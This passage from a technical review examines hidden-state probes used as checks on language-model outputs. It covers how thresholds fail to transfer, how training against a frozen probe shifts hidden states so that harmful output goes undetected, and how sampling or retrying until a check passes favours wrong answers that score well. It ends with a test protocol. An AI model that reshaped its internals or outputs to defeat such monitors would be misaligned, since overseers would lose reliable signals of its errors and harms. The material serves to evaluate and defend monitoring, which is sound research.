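Some probes do transfer, but in both cases here the new task was close to the old one. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports good results across statements about city locations, medical uses of drugs and definitions of words, though it gives the best score over all layers. Sun and colleagues' detectors carried over from bare sums to word problems that needed only addition.

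Thresholds can also fail to transfer. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and used them on a seventh, aiming to accept at most 30% of wrong answers. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% on average, but in the worst fifth of cases they accepted 69% or more. A more cautious method of setting thresholds for new tasks reduced the average to 9%, but it also rejected about three-quarters of the right answers.

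### Training the model to satisfy the check

A developer with a good detector may want to use it as a training signal. This risks changing the hidden states until the detector stops firing, while the behaviour stays the same.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this with probes for harmful and dishonest text. A linear probe gives each token a score $z(h) = w^\top h + b$, which is positive when the text looks harmful. The model writes responses, and training adjusts it to reduce

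$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \max\big(0,\; 1 + z(h_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

where $T$ is the set of tokens in the responses. The second term penalises changes to the model's behaviour on ordinary requests. The first term reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower.

The researchers used two models of seven and eight billion parameters that comply with harmful requests. When they kept the probe frozen, the first term reached zero, but the average harmfulness of the responses stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had shifted the hidden states for harmful and harmless text in the same direction. If every $h$ becomes $h - cw$, then

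$$z(h - cw) = z(h) - c\,\lVert w \rVert^2$$

so every score falls by the same amount. Like the offset that made Qwen3-0.6B answer YES to every question, this leaves the ranking intact but puts every score on the same side of the threshold.

Results were much better when the researchers updated the probe after every training step. Harmfulness fell substantially, and probes for dishonesty made Qwen3-14B more honest. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, its score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. These scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers seem to have used the same 100 prompts to pick the best stage of training and to measure the scores. For harmfulness, they picked the stage on one set of prompts and confirmed the result on another.

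The less harmful models still didn't respond as a developer would want. They explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Many other responses were garbled. The probe penalised harmful text, but the training objective didn't specify what a good answer was.

In this experiment, new probes fitted to the trained models worked about as well as probes had before training. They separated harmful from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.85–0.90, and dishonest from honest text with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99. New probes also detected harmfulness about as well as before when the model had been trained against a frozen probe.

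Wehner and Fritz found that the effect of using a probe in training depends on how it is used. In one method, they had Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, write five replies to each toxic comment, used a probe to pick the least and most toxic replies, and trained the model to prefer the less toxic of the two. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe's AUROC was still 0.977. In the other method, they trained the model on toxic comments and added the probe's score as a penalty. Toxic replies rose to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty, and the probe's AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.942. A new probe fitted after training reached 0.973.

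Wehner and Fritz suggest that a direct penalty lets training alter the features the probe relies on. When the probe only ranks finished replies, training cannot alter those features directly. The evidence is thin. They ran each experiment once and measured toxicity on 100 comments, so the difference between 35% and 38% is three replies.

Both studies concern harmfulness, honesty or toxicity, so applying their results to checks on right and wrong answers is an inference. But the same failure could occur in the addition check. Training that rewarded agreement between the internal reading and the emitted digit could shift the hidden states until the two always matched. The model would add no better than before, and the check would no longer catch any errors. Updating the probe during training might prevent this, but it requires right answers. A computer can provide these for sums, but they are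 harder to get for open questions.

### Sampling until the check is satisfied

Filtering outputs also applies selection pressure, even though the model's weights stay fixed. If a program samples many answers and keeps the one that the check scores highest, it favours right answers, but also wrong answers that happen to score well. The more answers it samples, the more likely it is to find a wrong answer with a high score.

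To take an invented example, suppose 30% of a model's answers to a question are right and 1% are wrong answers that get the highest possible score. Otherwise the check is perfect and ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The program then picks a right answer if the $n$ samples include at least one right answer and none of the misleading ones, which has a probability of

$$A(n) = 0.99^n - 0.69^n$$

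The chosen answer's accuracy is 30% with one sample, 79% with five and 88% with ten, but then falls, reaching 37% with 100. Its score never falls as samples are added, so monitoring only the score would not reveal the decline. Testing with only five samples would not reveal it either.

Retrying until an answer passes has a similar effect. Suppose the check wrongly accepts 5% of wrong answers, and the model can't answer a particular question. The chance that a wrong answer has passed is 64% after 20 independent attempts and 92% after 50. Having the program withhold the answer after a set number of failed attempts limits this risk.

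If the developer later trains the model on the answers that passed, its training data will include the misleading ones. The preference method Wehner and Fritz used works this way, with five samples per comment. It reduced toxicity without making the probe unreliable, so moderate selection isn't necessarily harmful.

### A test protocol

The following procedure guards against each of these problems. It assumes that the researchers have labelled questions and access to the model's hidden states.

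1. *Use nested validation.* Divide the questions into five parts and set one aside. Choose the layer, type of probe, threshold and tolerance by cross-validation on the other four, then score the finished check once on the part set aside. Do this for each of the five parts. The average measures the whole procedure, including the choice of settings. Different samples or rewordings of the same question must stay in the same part.

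2. *Make sure there are enough errors.* A correction rate of 30% based on 30 wrong answers has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, compared with 3.4 points for 700. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* is a good model here. It divided its questions into 309 for training, 120 for validation and 170 for testing, and fixed a minimum of 30 wrong test answers in advance. A different way of labelling the answers later left 29, which the paper reports.

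3. *Hold out whole tasks.* Test the check on at least one new kind of question and one new answer format, without changing the threshold. Report the worst result as well as the average.

4. *Compare it with random directions.* For steering, use random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and on the same outputs. If the chosen direction beats all of 19 random ones, the probability of this happening by luck is one in 20. For a trained probe, the equivalent is a control task with random labels.

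5. *Compare it with direct replacement.* Train a probe of the same type, on the same data, to predict the right answer, and let it override the model when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Choose that threshold with the same nested validation. If the check does no better, comparing an internal reading with the output adds nothing. For a check that only flags errors, the comparison is a classifier trained directly on right and wrong answers.

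6. *Try something trivial.* Use the length of the output, or the gap between the scores of the top two tokens. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a simple rule based on length beat two kinds of probe in all 20 runs, even though one probe's training data included some of the solutions used in the test.

7. *Count fixed and broken answers separately.* If a method fixes $f$ answers and breaks $b$, and each change was as likely to do one as the other, the difference $f - b$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{f+b}$. For the 21 fixed and 16 broken answers in Goel and colleagues' recomputation test, the difference is 5 and the standard deviation is about 6, so the gain could easily be luck. Wrong answers that change to other wrong answers need a count of their own.

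8. *Repeat the test after any optimisation.* If the check has influenced training, measure accuracy against independent labels and fit a new probe to see whether errors are still detectable. If the check selects among samples, measure accuracy at the number of samples the system will actually use.
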